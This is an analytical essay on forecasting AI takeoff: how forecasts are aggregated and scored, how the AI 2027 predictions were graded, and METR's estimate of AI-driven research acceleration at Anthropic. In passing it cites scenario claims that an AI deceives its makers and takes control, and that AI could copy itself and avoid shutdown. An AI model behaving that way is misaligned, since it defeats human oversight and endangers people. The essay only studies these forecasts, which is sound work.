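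AI progress has been outpacing the panel's short-run forecasts. In the same wave, the median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In late 2025, experts had predicted that AI would solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after that survey closed.

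The wave that closed on 7 July 2026 is more directly relevant to takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* asked about a future in which AI progresses rapidly by 2030. The median expert expected advanced economies in that future to grow 5 percent a year in 2050, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent or more. At 5 percent, output doubles in 14 years, whereas Christiano's test for even a slow takeoff requires it to double in four. In the institute's "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. These experts therefore either expect something other than ability to limit growth or are keeping their forecasts close to the historical rate.

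Conditional questions like this can locate a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. Two people who accept both figures may still give different overall forecasts because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. The pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* applied forecasting to the research feedback loop and the possibility that it will compress many years of progress into months. Here too, forecasters can consider separately whether research will speed up that much and what would follow if it did.

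Wording can still make the answers to a question hard to interpret. The panel's designers wanted answers they could grade, so they asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. They then reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed that these are different quantities. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely, and expects 90 percent of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 20 percent to do so if it isn't. That panellist should predict a share of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 percent. The institute corrected its text, but nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering. Asking for each person's own probability as well would have been better.

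### Three ways to combine the same forecasts

Suppose five people give a fast takeoff probabilities of 2, 5, 10, 40 and 70 percent. Their mean is 25 percent and their median is 10. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability p becomes odds of p/(1 − p), and the organiser multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability:

(0.020 × 0.053 × 0.111 × 0.667 × 2.333)^(1/5) ≈ 0.179, and 0.179/1.179 ≈ 15 percent

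So the same five opinions can produce a headline figure of 10, 15 or 25 percent. The next table shows the effect of changing one person's answer at a time.

| Forecasts (%) | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10, 40, 70 | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| **0.01**, 5, 10, 40, 70 | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| 2, 5, 10, 40, **95** | 30% | 21% | 10% |
| 2, 5, **40**, 40, 70 | 31% | 20% | 40% |

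If the most sceptical person answers 0.01 percent instead of 2 percent, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds can fall by more than half. The geometric mean is therefore a risky choice if someone might write a tiny number carelessly. Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it can jump from 10 to 40 percent when the person in the middle changes sides.

The rules also differ when new evidence arrives. If everyone learns something that triples their odds, the geometric mean of odds also triples, so the organiser gets the same result by combining the forecasts before or after the news. With the arithmetic mean, combining them before the news gives 51 percent and combining them afterwards gives 40. If one of the five forecasters is right and nobody knows which, 51 percent is correct, because the news is also a reason to put more trust in those who had expected a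 fast takeoff.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense than the arithmetic mean when each person has a different piece of the evidence. The median makes more sense when some answers may be mistakes or attempts to sway the result. An organiser should choose the rule before seeing the forecasts, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the one that gives the answer they like.

### Averages that hide two camps

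No rule for combining forecasts can produce a useful single number from two groups whose forecasts hardly overlap. The adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Their mean is 10 percent, and their geometric mean of odds gives 1.7 percent. Neither figure describes the typical view in either group. A policymaker who heard only "10 percent" might think experts broadly agreed that the risk was moderate.

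In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Organisers should therefore publish the whole spread of forecasts and, where the answers form clusters, each cluster's size, median and main reason. Reasons matter even when the forecasts are similar. In the panel's late 2025 survey, people who gave similar forecasts for the value of AI companies and data centre construction disagreed about why. Some described a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue.

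### Agreement that counts for little

Combining forecasts works because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes that they share don't. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty people are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty people are worth about seven. Finding two people who have read different things can therefore do more good than adding eighty who have read the same ones.

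The AI Futures Project's forecasters all agreed on their November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, but they were responding to the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. The forecasters may well have been right to respond to this estimate, but METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Because an error in the estimate would mislead all the forecasters at once, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

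Large crowds can also be biased. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Adding weak forecasters can make a group's forecast worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting programs with a team of professionals on a scale where zero means equal performance. The ten best programs together scored −0.26, while all 274 together scored −12.08. Takeoff forecasters can't be selected this way, because nobody has a record of forecasting takeoffs.

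AI programs could give a human group a cheap extra opinion. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test. Most takeoff forecasts are conditional. Programs built on the same model are also likely to share its mistakes, so asking ten of them may be little more informative than asking one.

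### Finding a crux

When two sides can't agree, they can look for a crux, a question whose answer they predict differently and would change their minds over. The Forecasting Research Institute scores possible cruxes by how much the answers would change people's beliefs. In a worked example from the institute's *adversarial collab* code page, Eve puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent and the chance of a deadly cyberattack before 2030 at 15 percent. Her 3 percent would stay the same if the attack happened, so the question has no value as a crux for her, however alarming it sounds.

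The next table gives a made-up crux for takeoff. Two people disagree about whether Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive within a year of the Automated Coder (AC). The observation is that, within three months of AC, some company halves its training costs without using more chips for research.

| | Expects a fast takeoff | Expects a slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of TED-AI within a year, now | 60% | 10% |
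| Chance of the observation | 70% | 20% |
| Probability of TED-AI if it happens | 75% | 30% |
| Probability of TED-AI if it doesn't | 25% | 5% |

Each person's current probability has to equal the average of their two later ones, weighted by how likely they think each result is. For the first person, 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 25 = 60. The gap between the two people is now 50 points. It would shrink to 45 if costs halved and to 20 if they didn't, so this crux could settle much more of the disagreement if costs didn't halve.

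Real cruxes have been weaker. One of the best that the adversarial collaboration found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The events that would most sway one group mostly differed from those that would most sway the other. Progress in many AI capabilities made a poor crux, though it may be a better one for disputes about timelines. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected powerful AI sooner also expected faster gains on benchmarks.

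Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most about the final stage of takeoff, so they had trouble finding an earlier event to bet on. They settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expects smoother progress, gave it 8 percent, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability, someone who had considered their views equally likely should then have favoured his by about two to one. That shift is small although the event was striking, and a faster but steady trend could have produced the medal as easily as a sudden jump.

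## Recording predictions and grading them

When Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI would win an Olympiad medal, they fixed the test, the date and their probabilities in advance, so nobody had to argue afterwards about who had come closer. Scenario writers rarely do all of this, so their readers have to decide what a sentence in the story meant after they already know what happened.

### From a story to claims

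A scorable claim has a date, a measurable quantity, a probability and a named source that will settle it. *AI 2027* contains more dates and numbers than most stories, but people who tried to check it still had difficulty.

In the scenario, companies "frequently" update their models by late 2025. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog took this to mean retraining every day or week, and gave the prediction a B at best. One of the authors replied that the scenario doesn't include retraining that often until early 2027. Another reader asked what time horizon the scenario implied for the end of 2026, at an 80 percent success rate. The project had given about three working weeks from its old model and about a year from its new one, so a result of two months would exceed the first figure and fall far short of the second.

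The data source used to grade a prediction can matter just as much. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company would be worth about $1 trillion in April 2026. In the discussion of an article on the blog Second Thoughts, a reader cited OpenAI's official valuation of $852 billion, while Lifland preferred the valuation implied by private share trading, which was slightly above $1 trillion. Both sources are reasonable, but the prediction is correct only if graded by private share trading.

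Outsiders can sometimes make a vague prediction precise enough to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. It defines "powerful AI" and puts the chance at around 6 percent. Even a carefully worded prediction can be hard to grade, though. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author thought AI had clearly proved this wrong, then found on rereading that the case was more ambiguous.

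### Two scoring rules

Once a claim has a probability, a scoring rule can compare it with the outcome. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability of the event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Christiano gave the Olympiad medal 8 percent, so he scored (0.08 − 1)², or 0.85. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent, so he scored 0.71 or better.

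The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

−ln(probability of the actual outcome)

Lower scores are again better. Christiano scored −ln 0.08, or 2.53, and Yudkowsky scored −ln 0.16, or 1.83. The difference, 0.69, is the natural logarithm of 2, which matches the two-to-one shift in Yudkowsky's favour.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most when something happens that a forecaster thought very unlikely. Suppose a fast takeoff happens after one sceptic gave it a 1 percent chance and another gave it 0.1 percent. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A sceptic who had said zero would get an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule.

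Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely, and says so, can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Claiming to be certain the event will happen would raise the expected score to 0.30, a worse result, since lower is better.

The table applies both rules to four of *AI 2027*'s statements about 2025. The probabilities are made up, because the story has none.

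| Claim | Source of settlement | Probability | Happened? | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025 | Company statements | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| An AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025 | Developers' published results | 50% | No | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI is worth $500 billion by the end of June 2025 | Its latest share sale | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
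| The leading American company is at least three months ahead of its rivals at the end of 2025 | A panel of judges | 70% | No | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Average | | | | 0.25 | 0.69 |

This forecaster did no better than someone who said 50 percent every time.

Without stated probabilities, a reader can't distinguish a bad forecast from a detail that the authors expected to get wrong. Three of the four claims failed, so treating every sentence in the story as certain would give an average Brier score of 0.75 and an infinite logarithmic score. But the authors were never certain. Lifland told Filan on the AXRP podcast that the story's account of what the AIs want had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. If that account were assigned a 15 percent probability and proved wrong, its Brier score would be only 0.02.

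### The pace multiplier

The authors of *AI 2027* measured how fast the world was moving through their story. If some quantity takes 16 months to reach a level that it reaches in 12 months in the story, its pace is 12/16, or 0.75. They averaged the paces of several quantities and used the result to stretch the rest of the story:

projected date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the event in the story) / pace

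In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (12 February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions against what had happened by the end of 2025. They concluded that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction and growth in computing power was mostly on pace, but OpenAI's valuation and scores on SWE-bench Verified had fallen behind. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

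In the story, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year, at 33 months. Dividing both intervals by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The calculation delays the start of the takeoff and also lengthens the takeoff itself, from 12 months to more than 18. Nothing observed in 2025 supports the longer takeoff. Scores on a set of programming problems might rise slowly for reasons unrelated to how fast automated researchers would improve AI.

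A pace of 65 percent is also less of a failure than it sounds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". An author who commented on Lunt's rival predictions said much the same of their own view. Someone who gave an 80 percent chance that progress would be slower than in the story would get an excellent Brier score of 0.04, given the pace that the project measured. The multiplier therefore measures the story's accuracy and is little evidence of how accurate its authors' actual beliefs have been.

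### What goes into the average

The 65 percent figure came from averaging the predictions within categories, such as revenue or computing power, and then averaging across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, which shifts the forecast dates by months.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest category average) | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
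| 65% (figure used) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% (mean of single predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about how capable it would make AI. This is a good reason, and it led them to the less flattering figure.

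The forecasters had less control over which curve counted as their prediction. The time horizons METR measured had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve they had originally published on a graph.

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent, with 75 percent as the working figure. The Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace and in early 2028 at 60 percent. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AC forward by one month to account for the method, which seems about the right weight to give it.

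The rise comes partly from faster progress and partly from a change the project made to its list of predictions. The project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Anyone comparing the two gradings also needs the August figure calculated with the old list, even though old predictions may be a poor guide to the current pace.

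The worst miss in August was public salience, measured by a survey that showed no increase in how much AI was on people's minds. The forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. In the discussion of the update by Lifland and colleagues, one forecaster considered dropping the category because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. Dropping it would have brought the projected dates forward. A critic replied that he trusted the survey more than the forecasters' impression that everyone was talking about AI, but he accepted that public awareness should be graded separately from timelines. That rule is sensible, but it would have been more convincing if someone had adopted it before the survey came out.

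### Late or slow

In February, uplift to AI software research scored lowest, at 17 percent of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts focused on this score, arguing that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65 percent mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17 percent was misleading. After they wrote the story, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI coding tools than without them. The trial led Kokotajlo and Lifland to lower their estimate of how much AI had been helping in April 2025. By their revised figures, AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it was at the start of the year.

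A made-up example shows the effect on the multiplier. Suppose the story has uplift rising from 1.30 to 1.50, and the authors later decide that it rose from 1.13 to 1.33. The increase is 0.20, as predicted, but measured from the original starting point of 1.30, uplift has risen by only 0.03, which is 15 percent of the predicted pace.

The projection depends on whether uplift is late or growing more slowly than expected. If uplift is nine months late but rising at the expected rate, the projected date for AC moves from January to October 2027. If it is rising at 17 percent of the expected pace, the date moves to the summer of 2035. A grader should therefore report the starting level and the rate of change separately. Lifland seems to have made a slip in the discussion when he described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean 83 percent of the predicted pace.

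Second Thoughts corrected its article, but the article's main point still holds. Nobody observes uplift directly, and the published estimates rest heavily on engineers' self-reports. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2 in a survey, while METR's trial had found a slowdown among a different group of programmers. An overall figure of 65 or 75 percent offers little reassurance if its most important component is also the least certain.

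### People who grade themselves

Self-grading is better than no grading. The AI Futures Project graded itself strictly on uplift but more generously elsewhere. It gave itself credit for a passage about companies training models on written rules for their behaviour, while admitting that companies already did this when the story came out. It also judged bioweapon capabilities to be "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their safety levels. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing the higher level.

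Forecasters who grade themselves have the most leeway when their predictions are vague. *AI 2027* predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the American leader in mid-2026. The August update on the AI Futures Project's blog puts the actual gap at about seven months, while the version that Lifland and colleagues posted on LessWrong puts it at about four. Both versions call the prediction basically right. It may well have been right, but the forecasters should have said beforehand how large an error they would accept.

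Outside graders also disagree. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found the world about a month behind the scenario, which would be 83 percent of the predicted pace after six months. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* concentrated on benchmarks for agents and gave a less favorable assessment, although its author acknowledged that agents can score poorly and still perform well in practice. FutureSearch's verdict is more persuasive. Its forecasters had studied the project's models before publication and predicted slower progress, so they had less reason than an author to grade the scenario generously. A year later, one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

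Grading a forecast also requires comparing it with other forecasts. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 to be 88 percent, but it was 81 percent, so *AI 2027* was not the only forecast that was too optimistic. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* came within about 10 percent on OpenAI's revenue, which suggests that its authors knew something about revenue that other forecasters didn't.

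### The records of two earlier forecasts

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between America and China. In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Claude check the main claims against the evidence available in March 2026. Investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the predictions, and benchmark scores had broadly matched them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives the example of a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best model Aschenbrenner cited had scored 60 percent. He expected AI to master them within a generation or two of models, and it did so in about 18 months.

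A reader of Harris's evaluation then built a scorecard for the essay's second anniversary. It listed the predictions about capabilities, the growth of computing and algorithms, and investment as on track, and the prediction that openly available models would fade as wrong. The predictions of general intelligence by 2027 and a formal government project to build it were still unresolved.

Verdicts like these are easier to read than a multiplier, but they depend on thresholds that nobody set in advance. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Harris found $60 billion at most and at first called this his clearest miss. After a commenter pointed out that it was still March and that the forecast was off by less than a factor of two, Harris softened the wording. Another commenter called the arms race the essay's biggest crux and saw no evidence of one. Harris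 replied that the evaluation had given the subject too little attention and added a section on it, so the result also depended on which claims the graders noticed.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* has the more impressive record. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with foreseeing four things:

- AI that reasons in writing before it answers
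- better results from letting models compute for longer
- sweeping American controls on chip exports
- training runs costing $100 million

These predictions count for more than a correct guess about next year's benchmark scores, because few people expected them at the time. But the authors chose this list themselves, and they acknowledge that the scenario also got many things wrong, including how effective AI propaganda would be. To judge the record properly, someone would have to list every claim in the scenario and find out how likely other informed people thought each one was in 2021.

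Both records are a reason to listen to these forecasters about the next few years of technology, but neither record includes a takeoff. Kokotajlo's scenario stops in 2026, before one begins, and the scorecard's unresolved predictions are the ones about general intelligence.

### Why early success is weak evidence about takeoff

One participant in the discussion at Second Thoughts said that *AI 2027* is "really two stories". In the first, AI improves more or less steadily until early 2027, and in the second it suddenly takes over most white-collar work. Correct predictions from the first story are weak evidence for the second, because people who reject the second often accept much of the first. Narayanan and Kapoor do so in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

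Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff gives a certain benchmark result an 80 percent chance, and someone who doesn't gives it 70 percent. If the result occurs, the odds on a fast takeoff should rise by a factor of 80/70, or 1.14. Ten such results would raise the odds by a factor of 3.8 if the results were independent, but they aren't, because the same advances drive most of the benchmarks.

Revenue has a similar weakness. Second Thoughts describes the roughly $60 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were bringing in as extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but very low for AI as capable as the benchmarks implied. People who expect a takeoff and people who expect bottlenecks can therefore both cite revenue as evidence.

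A forecaster can also get most of the inputs right and still miss badly. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a commenter quoted Alexander's review of two earlier forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power the money would buy, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and the figure turned out to be 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms become about 4 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. A grader who checked only spending and computing power would have rated both forecasts highly.

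Another commenter observed that nobody can yet grade *AI 2027*'s claims about alignment the way they grade benchmark scores. People might not be able to tell until very late whether its most frightening prediction, that an AI deceives its makers and takes control, is right.

Lifland disagreed with Second Thoughts' claim that the two views would hardly diverge before strong general intelligence. He expected plenty of evidence before then, but thought people would have to look for it and interpret it carefully. The best place to look is the research feedback loop. A randomised trial inside an AI company could measure how much AI speeds up whole research projects, including the wait for experiments. METR's evidence from autumn 2026 that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic is closer to such a measurement than any benchmark score, though it is an estimate rather than a trial result.

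Forecasters on both sides could also register predictions now about the months after AC. For example, they could each give a probability that, if AC arrives before 2031, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will fall at least tenfold within a year of AC, by Epoch AI's estimate. If one side gave this 60 percent and the other 10 percent, a fall that large would multiply the odds in favor of the first side's view by six, more than the ten benchmark results could together.

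## Revising a forecast after surprising evidence

When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, Kokotajlo expected to see little evidence about takeoff speeds in the following year. Ten months later, METR estimated that AI was already greatly speeding up research at Anthropic, and the project's forecasters moved their dates earlier by a year or more. Nobody had written a forecasting question about that report in advance, so the forecasters had to decide within days how much to believe it and what it implied.

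### Later, then earlier

In December 2025, the project pushed its forecast dates back. It brought them forward in April 2026 and much further forward in November 2026. The headline dates are hard to compare because the milestone changed. The forecasters also adjust their model's output to reach their own forecast, so the table lists median dates for the two separately.

| Forecast | Milestone | Model | Overall judgement |
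|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder (AC) | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | AC | | January 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | | End of 2028 |
| All the forecasters, November 2026 | SAR, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown | February 2027 | Some time in 2027 |

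Kokotajlo's two dates for SAR are about a year apart. Lifland's forecast moved further than the gap between his two dates, because his August date was for AC, which normally comes before SAR. If he now expects SAR in 2027, he must expect AC by then too, at least two years sooner than he did in August.

Little of the December delay came from changes in AI itself. With typical settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes only about seven months of that delay to slower growth in measured time horizons. The rest came from correcting mistakes, adding things the old model had left out and changing other estimates. In April, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for AC, which changed his date without any new measurement. Forecasters should say how much of each revision comes from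 corrections, new definitions and evidence, because only the evidence is a reason to think the world has changed.

Lifland's own adjustments are harder to judge. In December he added about a year and a half to the model's date, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and possible shortages of training data. A similar allowance in April 2025 had helped his forecast. This time, his forecast returned to January 2030 within eight months, earlier than the model's unadjusted date. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides, which seems a better response to unknown errors, since they can make a forecast too late as well as too early.

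### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence behind the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. Staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

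METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 times or 3 times. AP (2026) summarized the finding in one sentence, saying development was "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, and omitted both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

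The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

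METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

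Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the conclusions partly on trust. METR depends on companies for future access, and one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The team's conclusions are more convincing because they went against its expectations.

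Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change of pace. Data on unreleased models rule that out, but they don't rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well.

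The arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI had credited with an earlier acceleration, also doesn't seem to fully explain this one. Those models came out during METR's baseline period, so the baseline already includes some of their effect.

### From twice as fast to 2027

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two main figures into a single estimate that overall progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Their estimate matches a calculation that attributes 80 percent of the speed-up to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.74). The same calculation gives quite different answers for METR's other figures.

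| Starting point | Overall speed-up | AI's part, at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's plausible range | 1.3 | 1.23 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.31 |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 1.67 |
| METR's overall judgement | 2 | 1.74 |
| High end of METR's plausible range | 3 | 2.41 |

A factor of 1.7 was far outside what the project had expected. Its most aggressive model forecast in August, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. The factor was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story, although AI's help with research had scored worst in the project's February grading. A factor of 1.3 would have been much less surprising. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

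The project then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
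| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods give a date in 2027, but they aren't six separate pieces of evidence, because they rely heavily on METR's report or on other data from Anthropic. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute. Some methods may also give dates that are too late, because they ignore further speed-up from automation.

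The February date needs the most care. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This is sound if the model is right, but even the most aggressive settings gave such a future less than a 4 percent chance. The date therefore comes from the model's most extreme runs, which may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's effect had then grown more slowly than in most of the matching runs.

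Lifland and colleagues looked for the reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They sensibly let their overall forecast cover all of 2027 instead of adopting February.

### How far to trust reports of uplift

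The mid-2028 date relies on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. Such reports have been suspect since METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In a discussion started by wunan, one participant refused to believe a survey of Anthropic's heavy users that found a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, because the trial had shown that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The trial tested early-2025 tools, so it is poor evidence of how much AI helps now, but people may still misjudge their own speed when using better tools.

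In May, METR (2026) criticised a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report. It said that too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but only because of other evidence.

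Counting output avoids asking people how productive they feel, but it can overstate gains. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) still estimates that productivity more than doubled, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

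Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from the overall pace instead. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She asked how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress:

1. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If only software has sped up, it must have more than doubled its pace. It would need to improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
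2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have risen by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is therefore 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, and Cotra thinks this fits her calculation surprisingly well. But the calculation magnifies any error in its starting figure. If software used to supply half of all progress, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires 2.6 times as much labour at the second step, while a speed-up of 3 requires 25 times as much. METR's plausible range includes both speed-ups, so staff reports of 3 or 20 would have fitted too.

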